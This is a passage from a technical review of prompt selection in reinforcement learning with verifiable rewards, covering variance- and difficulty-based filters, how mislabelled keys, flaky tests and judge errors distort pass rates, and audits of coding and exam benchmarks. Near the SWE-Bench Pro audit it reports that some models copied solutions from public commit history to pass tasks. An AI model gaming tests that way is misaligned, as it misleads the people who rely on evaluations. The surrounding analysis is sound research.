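In the smaller runs the update reuses the same eight attempts, so the method needs three extra batches of sampling. With PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards, this lengthened each step from 220 to 280 seconds, but the model matched ordinary PPO's best accuracy in about half the steps or fewer. The method uses grades only to calculate p, so the score is the same whether the rewarded attempts are right or wrong. Foster and colleagues concede a version of this problem, noting that a question such as "I just flipped a coin. Is it heads or tails?" can score as highly learnable although there is nothing to work out.

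VCRL, the third method of this family, divides a group's variance by the largest possible variance and keeps the prompt if the result reaches a threshold. The threshold is 0.3 for the first 20 steps and 0.8 afterwards. With 16 attempts, a threshold of 0.8 admits groups with 5 to 11 rewarded attempts, the same groups that Bae and colleagues kept with their band of 0.3 to 0.7. VCRL differs in that it refills the batch from a memory bank of prompts that passed the test earlier when too few new prompts qualify, replaying each at most twice. Replaying prompts can be risky. Foster and colleagues found that training from a store of high-variance prompts that they refreshed only occasionally led to massive overfitting.

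### Predicting the pass rate before sampling

All of these filters spend attempts on prompts that they then reject. Other methods try to predict which prompts will produce mixed rewards. A prompt with uniform rewards in one pass through the data will often have them again in the next, so GRESO (2025) skips such prompts at random, with a probability that rises with each consecutive uniform group. CurES (2025) keeps a running Bayesian estimate of each prompt's pass rate and uses it to decide how often to sample the prompt and how many attempts to give it. Both methods shift attempts from prompts that the model always or never solves to uncertain ones.

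METIS gives the job of prediction to the model itself. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, show the model three prompts from the previous training step with the reward variance that each produced. The model then reads a new prompt and writes a guess between 0 and 0.25. The program samples full attempts only for the prompts with the highest guesses, and afterwards rewards the model for accurate guessing:

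guessing reward = 1 − (4 × (guessed variance − measured variance))²

The extra work adds about 4% to each step. Without the examples, 88% of the responses contained no usable guess because the model tried to solve the problem instead.

Zheng and colleagues compared METIS with PCL, which trains a separate network to predict a prompt's usefulness. METIS sampled 82–91% of the available prompts over a run, while PCL sampled only 39–46%. Sampling fewer prompts means repeating each one more often, along with any errors in it. METIS measures variance in the verifier's grades, so if a grading mistake gives mixed grades to a group of answers to the same prompt, METIS rewards the model for predicting that the prompt is informative. Some systems that write their own training problems also favour uncertain prompts, and those problems may have no answer key.

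In *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) predict where within a solution the uncertainty lies. A model may almost never solve a competition problem from the beginning, but solve it about half the time once it has found the key algebraic step. Their method, VSR, saves the beginnings of successful attempts and restarts from them, which turns a hard prompt into a set of uncertain ones.

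VSR also weights prompts slightly differently. Wang and colleagues looked for the way to allocate a fixed number of attempts that estimates the gradient most precisely. If gradients are of similar size everywhere, the best way is to sample each starting point in proportion to the product of how often the model reaches it and the standard deviation of its rewards, √(p(1 − p)). The standard deviation falls more slowly than the variance as p moves away from 0.5. At p = 0.1 it is still 60% of its maximum, while the variance is down to 36%, so this rule gives fairly hard prompts more weight than a rule based on variance would. VSR beat GRPO on most of the mathematics and game-playing benchmarks while generating fewer tokens per update. But it identifies successful attempts by their reward, so the beginning of a wrongly rewarded attempt can enter the store too.

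### Choosing the hardest prompts

Pikus and colleagues favour hard prompts outright. They consider which problems a developer should choose if they can afford to annotate only a tenth of a dataset. Before training, they sampled five attempts at each GSM8K problem to measure its pass rate. They then trained separate copies of the model on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, a tenth of middling difficulty and a random tenth. The figures below are the resulting gains in test accuracy, in percentage points.

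| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle | Random | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

Both Qwen models scored more than 30 points higher when trained on the hardest tenth of prompts than on the easiest tenth. Few developers would choose the easiest problems, so this comparison overstates the method's practical benefit. The lead over a random tenth was between 1 and 5 points. Even training on the random tenth raised Qwen3-14B's score by 35 points on problems meant for schoolchildren, so some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format. The lead over random selection was larger on a second task, tracking objects as people swap them, but the hardest tenth there was only about a dozen prompts. On AIME 2025, a much more difficult competition, the model trained on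 hard prompts solved 40% of the problems within eight tries and the untrained model solved 33%, a difference of one problem in 15.

The hardest tenth of prompts worked well because they kept producing mixed rewards. For Qwen3-4B, 34% of the training steps on hard GSM8K prompts had a mixed group, compared with 4% for easy ones. GSM8K is not very difficult for these models, and a model that solves a prompt with probability p = 0.2 still has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five attempts. Many of the "hardest" prompts were therefore within reach, and presumably became uncertain as the model improved. A dataset full of problems far beyond the model might give the opposite result, and other researchers have found the hardest prompts to be the least useful.

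Selection by difficulty can also happen during training. Foster and colleagues mention that Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi k1.5 by sampling prompts in proportion to one minus their pass rate. Under that rule, a prompt the model never solves gets the most attempts. If the prompt's answer key is wrong, the model gets many chances to hit on the key's wrong answer.

### The claim that GRPO underrates hard prompts

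*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that hard prompts need extra weight to correct a statistical error. Take a prompt with a pass rate of p = 0.1 and groups of eight attempts. GRPO learns nothing from groups with no rewards, and the average pass rate in the groups it can learn from is about 0.18. GRPO therefore compares each attempt with a baseline that is too high. Before any division by the standard deviation, a rewarded attempt should have an advantage of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, but it gets 0.79 on average and can never get more than 0.875. On easy prompts the baseline is too low, so GRPO penalises the occasional failures too lightly.

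The proposed remedy, HA-DW, keeps a running estimate C of the model's overall pass rate and compares each group's pass rate with it. It multiplies each advantage by a constant and by e^(+d) or e^(−d), where d is the distance between the two rates. On prompts with pass rates below C, it strengthens the rewarded attempts and weakens the penalties on the others. On easier prompts it does the reverse. If C is 0.5 and one attempt in eight earns a reward, d is 0.375. Leaving the constant aside, the rewarded attempt then counts about 45% more, even if its reward is a grading mistake, and the failures count about 31% less.

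The statistical argument is weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues themselves note that the error disappears when one averages over all groups, including those that GRPO ignores. In the version that only subtracts the mean and uses groups of eight, a prompt's average update is 7/8 of its exact value, whether the prompt is hard or easy. Hard prompts produce updates less often than easy ones, but those updates are correspondingly larger than the prompt's average, so hard prompts do not lose out over a long run.

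HA-DW may still be useful for emphasising difficult problems. It improved GRPO on all three models Yang and colleagues tried, and for Qwen3-4B-Base the improvement came from the harder levels of the MATH500 benchmark, where accuracy rose by 3.4 points. These results are evidence for upweighting hard prompts, but not for the explanation.

### How large the gains are

The table gives average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, after training with ordinary GRPO and after adding each method.

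| Method | Favours | Model | Training data | GRPO | With method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band of 0.3–0.7 (Bae and colleagues) | Uncertain | Qwen2.5-7B | NuminaMath | 39.6 | 41.8 |
| LILO (Foster and colleagues) | Uncertain | Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ57K | 35.5 | 37.1 |
| *VCRL* | Uncertain | Qwen3-4B-Base | DAPO-Math-17K | 41.8 | 49.4 |
| METIS (Zheng and colleagues) | Uncertain | Qwen3-4B-Base | DAPO-Math-17K | 27.6 | 28.8 |
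| HA-DW (Yang and colleagues) | Hard | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics problems | 46.5 | 48.7 |

Most of the gains are between one and three points, but VCRL's is much larger. METIS also favours high-variance prompts and was used to train the same base model on the same problems, yet its gain was smaller. The two experiments used different benchmarks and settings, so the difference may not be due to the methods. METIS's gain on this model is about the size of the variation between repeated runs, though on a larger model it reached its best result 2.1 times as fast as random sampling.

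Bae and colleagues' headline result is a gain of up to 12% in less than half the training steps of standard GRPO. The 12 points are the improvement on one benchmark over the fine-tuned model before any reinforcement learning. The improvement over plain GRPO on that benchmark was 4.8 points. With their narrowest band, 0.4 to 0.6, the 3-billion-parameter model overtook plain GRPO in less than half the updates, but the saving in time was smaller because the program had to generate and reject many more attempts to fill each batch.

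Nobody deliberately corrupted the labels in the main experiments with LILO, VCRL, METIS, the pass-rate bands or hard-prompt selection. Yang and colleagues tested robustness to reward noise in a supplementary experiment, and other researchers have run DAPO with half of the labels wrong. The main experiments probably included some wrong labels anyway, because large public problem collections are unlikely to have perfect answer keys. Favouring uncertain prompts still usually improved accuracy on separate test problems at whatever error rate those collections have. This matches Swayamdipta and colleagues' finding in supervised learning that difficult examples were worth keeping as long as few of them were mislabelled. The main experiments do not show how many errors the methods can tolerate.

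### Software-engineering agents

Avoiding useless prompts matters most when each attempt is long. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to fix bugs in real software repositories, where each attempt could last up to 150 turns or 90 minutes. The verifier gave a reward only if the repaired program passed every test, both those that reproduced the bug and those that checked existing behaviour.

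To select the training tasks, Song and colleagues had two stronger models make between 3 and 12 attempts at each reported bug. The models fixed most bugs either every time or never. Song and colleagues kept only the bugs with mixed outcomes, used these to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning, and matched the reinforcement learning data to the same distribution. This rule favours tasks that are uncertain for the stronger models, and those tasks may be hard for the model in training. Fine-tuning brought the agent, built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, to 57.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests, and reinforcement learning raised this to 61.4%. That gain reflects reinforcement learning as a whole, not the filter alone.

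Mixed outcomes in such tasks can have causes other than the difficulty of the bug. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of the agent's attempts ran out of time, turns or tokens before it submitted a repair, and they scored 0. Song and colleagues later tested the code these attempts had left behind and found that about 24% of them had fixed the bug. An agent that repairs a bug every time but submits the repair only half the time has a pass rate of one half, and a variance-based rule would rank that bug at the top. Song and colleagues changed the procedure to submit unfinished work automatically, with a correct repair earning half of the usual reward.

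## Why mislabelled and ambiguous prompts look hard or uncertain

In SWE-Master, the agent left some repairs unsubmitted, which lowered the pass rate of bugs it could already fix. Wrong answer keys and faulty tests can also lower any prompt's pass rate, which is the main reason to expect mistakes among prompts that look hard. But some faults raise the pass rate, and others keep it at exactly zero, where GRPO gets no training signal.

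### Where each fault lands

Let p be the chance that an attempt would satisfy a perfect verifier. The table gives the expected pass rate under a faulty verifier for a prompt that would be easy without the fault (p = 0.9) and one that would be hard (p = 0.1). A flaky test can give different results on the same code.

| Fault | Expected pass rate | If p = 0.9 | If p = 0.1 | Typical grading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
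| Wrong answer key | Chance of giving the key's wrong answer | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.9 | Both kinds |
| Ambiguous task; half the attempts take the intended reading | 0.5p | 0.45 | 0.05 | False negative |
| Flaky test; correct code passes half the time | 0.5p | 0.45 | 0.05 | False negative |
| Strict tests that accept half of the correct solutions | 0.5p | 0.45 | 0.05 | False negative |
| Weak tests that accept half of the incorrect solutions | p + 0.5(1 − p) | 0.95 | 0.55 | False positive |

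A wrong answer key makes an easy prompt look hard or impossible. If the model solves the prompt nine times in ten, at most one attempt in ten can match the key, and usually none will, because a typing error rarely matches any of the model's answers. A match is more likely on a prompt that the model usually gets wrong. If half of the attempts make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, the pass rate is one half, and a variance-based rule ranks the prompt at the top. When the key comes from a majority vote among the model's own attempts, a wrong key always matches the most common answer.

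In the table, ambiguity, flaky tests and strict tests move the easy prompt's pass rate into the middle of the range, which raises its reward variance from 0.09 to about 0.25. They push the hard prompt's pass rate further down, which lowers its variance to about 0.05. With weak tests, the model appears to solve the easy prompt nearly every time, while the hard prompt looks uncertain and 82% of its rewards go to incorrect attempts. A rule that favours uncertain prompts will therefore tend to select easy tasks with strict tests and hard tasks with weak ones.

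Some faults also become more prominent as the model improves. Suppose that a task's tests accept only half of the correct solutions. When the model solves the task half the time, its pass rate is 0.25. When it solves the task every time, its pass rate is 0.5, so the prompt looks most uncertain when the model has nothing left to learn from it. Over the same period, the pass rate on a sound prompt would have risen from 0.5 to 1, and the prompt would have dropped out of the selection. The pass rate on the faulty prompt can rise above 0.5 if the model learns which solutions the tests accept, such as answers written as decimals, but the model cannot learn a general way to guess details that a task never mentions.

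### How selecting failures concentrates mistakes

Suppose 50 of 1,000 problems have wrong answer keys that the model never matches. A model that solves 90% of the sound problems on its first attempt will fail 95 of them, along with all 50 flawed ones. Flawed problems are 5% of the set but 34% of the failures. Their share of the failures would be 7% for a model that solves 30% of the sound problems, and 84% for one that solves 99%.

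The hard prompts in the same dataset can therefore include few mistakes for one model and be mostly mistakes for another. Flawed prompts should be most concentrated among the hard ones late in training or when the problems are easy for the model, and only mildly concentrated when the problems are truly difficult. However, the flawed prompts in this example all have a pass rate of zero, so they provide no learning signal in GRPO. A count of failures does not show how many flawed prompts produce mixed rewards.

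### Software tasks that models fail

To screen out flawed tasks, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidates before choosing the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which Song and colleagues tested SWE-Master. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details, in 18.8% they checked for features the task description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other flaws.

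One of the overly strict tests belongs to pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user had asked for its diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the request. A model that adds the feature under any other function name fails with an import error before the tests check what its code does. The pass rate is therefore zero unless the model guesses or remembers the name.

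An example of a missing requirement comes from sympy, a mathematics library. The original programmer fixed three problems with the function `nthroot_mod` in a single change. The task describes only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two. A model that happens to rewrite the function more thoroughly might pass, so a task like this can produce mixed rewards.

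OpenAI gives no flaw rate for the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, so the figure of 59.4% does not show that flaws are more common among hard tasks. If those 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 or so flawed tasks would make up 16% of the benchmark, and all of them would be hard. If 59.4% of the 362 were also flawed, flaws would be equally common in both groups. Strict tests fail most correct solutions, so they are presumably rarer among tasks that a model solves every time. Weak tests should be more common among those tasks, and an audit of failures would miss them.

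Memorisation can also make a flawed task look easy. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to Django having added the parameter around version 4.1. The task would be nearly impossible for a model that had not memorised this.

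OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. People reviewed only the flagged tasks. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Five engineers per task also reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the 731. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

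These percentages are accurate only if the 445 unflagged tasks are sound, so the true share may be higher. The filter also used records of failed attempts to look for flaws, which probably made it better at finding tasks whose tests reject correct solutions than tasks whose tests accept incorrect ones. The engineers still named weak tests as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so for 4.1%. Some task descriptions contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task from the OpenLibrary project whose description asks for one space where the hidden test expects two.

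Many of the broken tasks cannot have been very hard for the best models. The top pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. To reach 80.3%, even a model that passed every sound task would have to pass at least 28% of the broken ones by the agents' count, or 42% by the engineers' count. Weak tests probably account for some of these passes. Another cause is cheating. The Decoder reports that some models had copied the solution from the project's public commit history.

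### Questions that models had to fail

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a direct test of the effects of selecting for difficulty. It contains 2,500 questions from specialists in many subjects, each accepted only if leading models had failed to answer it. A question with a wrong answer key could pass this filter more easily, because a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

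The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the benchmark's chemistry and biology questions against published literature and found about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading. The benchmark's makers later did their own check and put the figure at 18%. Selecting questions that models failed may not be the only cause of these errors. The original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully, so many errors would have remained under any selection rule.

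For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam with specialists and several AI models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not resolve the remaining 689. The number of repairs overstates the number of bad grades, because many repairs changed only the worked solution, which the grader does not use.

One of the faulty keys concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each token. The question asked how often the second model accepts a draft if the two models are identical. The acceptance probability is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a token, capped at 1. For identical models the ratio is 1, so the answer is exactly 1. The key gave "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics processors introduce small rounding differences. A model that understands the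 technique would score zero every time for giving the right answer.

Zhai and colleagues then tested seven models on the questions whose wording or answer they had changed. GPT-5.2 scored 14.4% on the original versions and 52.5% on the repaired ones, and all seven models gained between 30 and 40 percentage points. This is better evidence than an error count because it compares the same questions before and after correction. The repaired questions were also fairly easy by the standards of the exam. All seven models scored higher on them than on the full corrected exam, where GPT-5.2 scored 43.3%.

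The comparison probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. Zhai and colleagues treated repeated failure by strong models as a reason to recheck a question, so they were more likely to find faults in questions that models failed. Models also proposed some of the repairs, which may have biased the new keys towards answers that models tend to give, although specialists made the final decision. The full exam still includes the 689 unsettled questions, some of which presumably have wrong keys that lower every model's average.

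Calibration error measures the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on the repaired questions, so much of its apparent overconfidence came from the grading. A wrong answer key can cause a confident model to be consistently marked wrong, whereas a model that finds a question too hard might give varied answers. Faulty wording had a milder effect. The models' average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after Zhai and colleagues repaired the wording of defective questions.

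None of these audits had people review random samples from each range of pass rates without knowing which range a prompt came from, which would be the most direct way to measure how flaws vary with difficulty. In supervised learning, Swayamdipta and colleagues' blind relabelling came close. The before-and-after scores on Humanity's Last Exam are good evidence that wrong answer keys make questions look hard, but they do not show what share of the hard prompts in an ordinary training set have wrong keys.

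### Graders that make more errors on hard problems

A sound prompt with a correct answer key can still look harder than it is if the grader rejects correct responses. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that GPT-4o, judging answers without the key, rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The survey by Gupta and Joshi cites this result. The experiment had 15 models answer mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions 64 times each, and measured a question's difficulty by the average pass rate across the models. The models then judged a selection of the answers.

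A judge model without an answer key often works out its own answer and compares it with the response. Its own answer is more often wrong on hard problems, so it rejects correct responses. Zhou and colleagues found that 39.1% of GPT-4o's explanations for rejecting correct responses to hard problems contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how often ordinary models caught incorrect responses, though two models that reason at length before judging caught more of them on easier problems.

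Suppose a judge also accepts 30% of incorrect responses, whatever the difficulty. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time and the judge rejects 49% of its correct responses, the pass rate is 0.2 × 0.51 + 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.34. The problem looks moderately uncertain, but 70% of its rewards go to incorrect responses. If the model solves another problem 90% of the time and the judge rejects 0.6% of its correct responses, the pass rate is about 0.92, and 3% of the rewards go to incorrect responses. A rule that favours uncertain prompts would choose the first problem, where the judge is less reliable.

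The judge may also miss more errors as the model improves. In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the incorrect mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves or make basic arithmetic errors, whereas a strong model can make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. Zhou and colleagues compared different finished models rather than one model throughout training, so the judge's detection rate might fall less during a single run.

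Most verifiers for mathematics have the answer key, so they don't need to solve the problem, and their errors depend more on the form of the answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers accept an average of 86–93% of correct mathematics answers, but only 35–58% of correct answers to general science questions, which people can phrase in many ways. They also cite a set of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct, most often rejected because the checker failed to handle differences in language, formatting or notation. A whole subject can therefore look hard because its answers are difficult to compare with the key.

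These errors also tend to affect a whole group of attempts. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's failures on different attempts in a group of eight, where 0 means the failures are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. Part of the correlation may reflect how hard the prompts are. If a model always writes an answer in the same unaccepted form, the checker rejects every attempt, and the prompt gives GRPO no training signal.

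### Tests with random results

Flaky tests can produce mixed rewards even when every attempt is the same. If correct code passes a test 95% of the time, a group of eight identical correct programs has about a one-in-three chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of mixed rewards. Several slightly unreliable tests can have the same effect. If a program must pass ten tests and each fails at random 1% of the time, correct code fails the suite about 10% of the time. These differences in reward carry no information about the code, but a variance-based rule treats them as a learning signal.

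Developers of software agents look for flaky tests by running them repeatedly. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, ran each task's tests 50 times and removed tasks with inconsistent results, which usually came from calls to outside services or small inaccuracies in decimal arithmetic. They also removed tasks whose tests would force the agent to guess a name, as in the pylint example, and tasks that were too large or that a language model had rated as poor. Together these filters removed 66% of the tasks, cutting the set from 21,336 to 7,249. Flaky tests therefore account for at most 66% of the original tasks, and probably far fewer, because the other filters also removed some.

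*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter limit. It kept only tasks that gave consistent results in three runs. This left 3,472 tasks, including 2,272 of the 2,438 in the SWE-Gym training set, so at most 7% of SWE-Gym failed the filter. But three runs catch only the most unreliable tests. A test that fails 5% of the time gives the same result in all three runs 86% of the time, but in all of 50 runs only 8% of the time. Even 50 runs would miss most tests that fail 1% of the time, though those tests also produce far fewer wrong rewards.

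### Sound prompts with low pass rates

Many hard prompts have nothing wrong with them. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied mathematics problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model earned some reward for it during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained each model three times and counted a problem as unlearnable or learnable only if all three runs agreed. The table shows percentages of the initially hard problems, and its last row covers those that earned no reward in at least one run.

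| Outcome | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable | 30.2 | 21.9 | 16.7 |
| Learnable | 25.6 | 31.6 | 14.2 |
| No reward | 23.5 | 37.7 | 47.2 |

Chen and colleagues tested whether some problems were unlearnable because they produced too few correct attempts. They gave every problem exactly one correct and seven incorrect attempts per update, replaying old successes where necessary, but the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems remained. It also remained when they loosened GRPO's limits on each update, and when they trained the model directly on correct solutions to the problems.

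Chen and colleagues then compared the updates that different problems produce. Correct attempts at easy problems changed the model's parameters in similar directions, so practice on one problem could help with others. The updates from correct attempts at unlearnable problems had little in common with those from other problems or with each other. The researchers also had GPT-5 write problems similar to the unlearnable ones, as well as simpler subproblems. The model learned many of these but still made little progress on the originals. They conclude that the model represents the unlearnable problems badly, and that reinforcement learning cannot easily fix this.

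The reasoning behind the rewarded attempts was also poor. One problem asks for the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. This means that neither x + y nor z exceeds 4, so the region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8, a height of 4 and a volume of 32. The model described the region as a square with some corners at negative coordinates, computed an area of 256, multiplied it by an unexplained factor of one eighth, and got 32. This matched the correct answer key, so the attempt was rewarded even though its reasoning was wrong. With prolonged training, the reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply, but accuracy on separate problems fell at the same time.

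A wrong answer key could produce a similar pattern of occasional rewards, bad reasoning and no lasting improvement. Chen and colleagues varied the training method and the surrounding problems but kept the original keys, so some of their unlearnable problems may be mislabelled. The pattern can also occur with a correct key, as it did in their volume problem.

A third possibility is that poor measurement makes some problems look unlearnable. Chakma and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 problems and five training runs, though with a shorter response limit. The problems that Chen and colleagues had called unlearnable improved by about 4 percentage points per 100 training steps, compared with 11 points for the learnable ones. The evidence from the updates also weakened. Hard problems have fewer correct attempts to average over, so their updates are noisier and look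 less alike. In the new experiment, the updates for easy problems were 2.3 times as similar to one another as those for unlearnable problems. The ratio fell to 1.5 when Chakma and colleagues used the same number of correct attempts for both, so a real difference probably remains.

The set of problems classed as unlearnable varied with the exclusion rule and between training runs. Chakma and colleagues began with 292 problems that the model had solved at most 10% of the time in 128 attempts. The original rule excludes a problem if at least one training run produced no reward on it, which left 74 problems after five runs. Excluding only the problems that earned no reward in any of the five runs left 228. Testing a single unchanged model twice reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between runs, so most of it came from sampling.

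This instability affects any rule that selects hard prompts. When Chakma and colleagues labelled prompts as hard using 8 to 16 attempts each and then repeated the test, only 63–73% of the prompts labelled hard in either test were labelled hard in both. They estimate that 90% agreement would take 242 attempts per prompt. A list of the hardest prompts based on an ordinary group of eight attempts therefore contains many that look hard only by chance, which lowers the proportion of flawed prompts on the list.

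A record of no reward is weak evidence of a flaw for the same reason. Golubev and colleagues dropped tasks that their agent had never solved, reasoning that these were probably unsolvable. In Chakma and colleagues' experiment, the original rule had excluded 218 problems because they earned no reward in at least one run, and the model solved 116 of these at least once in 128 later attempts. The other 102 earned no reward. Wrong answer keys could explain some of those failures, but so could the limits of a model with half a billion parameters, and someone would have to check the keys to find out.

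## How selection and reward scaling magnify a grading mistake

A flawed prompt can gain influence over training in two ways. A selection rule may choose it more often than sound prompts, and the advantage formula may give its rewards extra weight. The three calculations below use invented error rates, so they illustrate how large each effect could be but do not estimate its size in a real run.

### The share of flawed prompts in a batch

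Suppose 5% of a dataset's prompts are flawed, and a filter keeps 25% of the sound ones. If the filter keeps 60% of the flawed prompts, it keeps 30 flawed and about 238 sound prompts out of every 1,000, so flawed prompts make up 11.2% of the batch. If it keeps only 10% of the flawed prompts, they make up 2.1%. A filter can therefore more than double the share of flawed prompts or cut it by more than half, depending on how many of them it keeps.

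How often a filter keeps a faulty prompt depends mostly on the fault. Suppose a filter keeps groups of eight attempts in which two to six earn a reward. An easy task with two plausible readings, only one of which the key accepts, might have a pass rate of 0.45, and the filter would keep it 92% of the time. If a prompt has a wrong key that the model matches once in a hundred attempts, the filter would keep it only 0.3% of the time. Dynamic sampling lets more wrong keys through because it keeps every group with mixed rewards. The chance of mixed rewards is 1 − s^G − (1 − s)^G, where s is the pass rate and G is the group size. When s is small, this is roughly G × s, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, which gives about 8% for the wrong key.

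The share of flawed prompts can rise while their number per step falls. The filter that keeps 60% of the flawed prompts reduces a batch of 1,000 prompts to 268 and the number of flawed ones from 50 to 30. If the program then draws new prompts until the batch is full, the step contains 112 flawed prompts. With the filter that keeps 10% of the flawed prompts, a refilled batch contains only 21.

These counts include prompts that have no effect on the model. Dynamic sampling discards only those prompts and refills the batch with groups that do affect the model, in the same proportion of flawed to sound as before. Each step then includes more mistakes, but it also includes more sound prompts, and training may need fewer steps. Selecting prompts within a band of pass rates or ranking them by variance is riskier, because it also discards groups the model could have learned from. If most of those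 groups are sound, each remaining mistake has more influence.

### How far to trust a reward

The second calculation concerns a single reward. If p is the true chance that the model solves a prompt, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a rewarded attempt is correct:

P(correct | rewarded) = p(1 − ρ−) / [p(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p)ρ+]

The table assumes a verifier that never rejects a correct attempt (ρ− = 0) and rewards 2% of incorrect ones (ρ+ = 2%).

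| True success rate p | Correct rewards per 1,000 attempts | False positives per 1,000 attempts | Chance that a reward is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 10 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 19 | 72% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 20 | 34% |

Rewards become unreliable on hard prompts mainly because there are so few correct attempts to reward. The number of false positives only doubles between the top and bottom rows. As a rule of thumb, about half of the rewards are wrong once the model's success rate has fallen to the verifier's false-positive rate. False negatives make this worse. If the verifier also rejected 49% of correct attempts, as GPT-4o did when it judged the hardest problems without a key, the share of rewards that go to correct attempts at p = 0.05 would drop from 72% to 57%.

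Penalties on very easy prompts have the same weakness. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct attempts and the model solves a prompt 99% of the time, about two thirds of the unrewarded attempts are correct.

Uncertain prompts are fairly safe from both problems because correct and incorrect attempts are about equally common, so a small error rate changes little. But when a task has two readings and the key accepts only one, half of the correct attempts may still go unrewarded. Favouring uncertain prompts over hard ones therefore exposes training less to false positives but more to ambiguity.

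*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that even with unreliable rewards, methods like GRPO push the model in the right direction on average, as long as the verifier rewards correct attempts more often than incorrect ones. In the bottom row of the table, the verifier rewards all of the correct attempts and 2% of the incorrect ones, so the average update is in the right direction even though most of the rewards are false. However, this assumes that the false positives fall at random on many different wrong attempts. If they keep falling on the same behaviour, the model can learn it.

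### The weight of a lone reward

Gupta and Joshi cite an idealised analysis in which GRPO makes a model more likely to succeed than the reference model it started from. The analysis applies to any reward that is either 1 or 0, so they note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

How strongly it amplifies a reward depends on how many other attempts in the group also earned one. With rewards of 1 and 0, the formula for the advantage simplifies to:

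advantage of a rewarded attempt = √(number unrewarded / number rewarded)

advantage of an unrewarded attempt = −√(number rewarded / number unrewarded)

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives the same expression, in which the size of the advantage depends only on the mix of outcomes in the group. The table applies this expression to groups of eight. The last column gives the advantage of a rewarded attempt when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

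| Rewarded attempts | Each rewarded attempt | Each unrewarded attempt | Each rewarded attempt, without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.13 |

In a group of eight attempts, a lone rewarded attempt gets 2.65 times the advantage it would get if three others were also rewarded. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, the ratio would still be 1.75, because a lone reward is further above the group's mean. Larger groups raise the advantage further, to 7.9 for one reward among 64 attempts, although the update then averages over eight times as many attempts.

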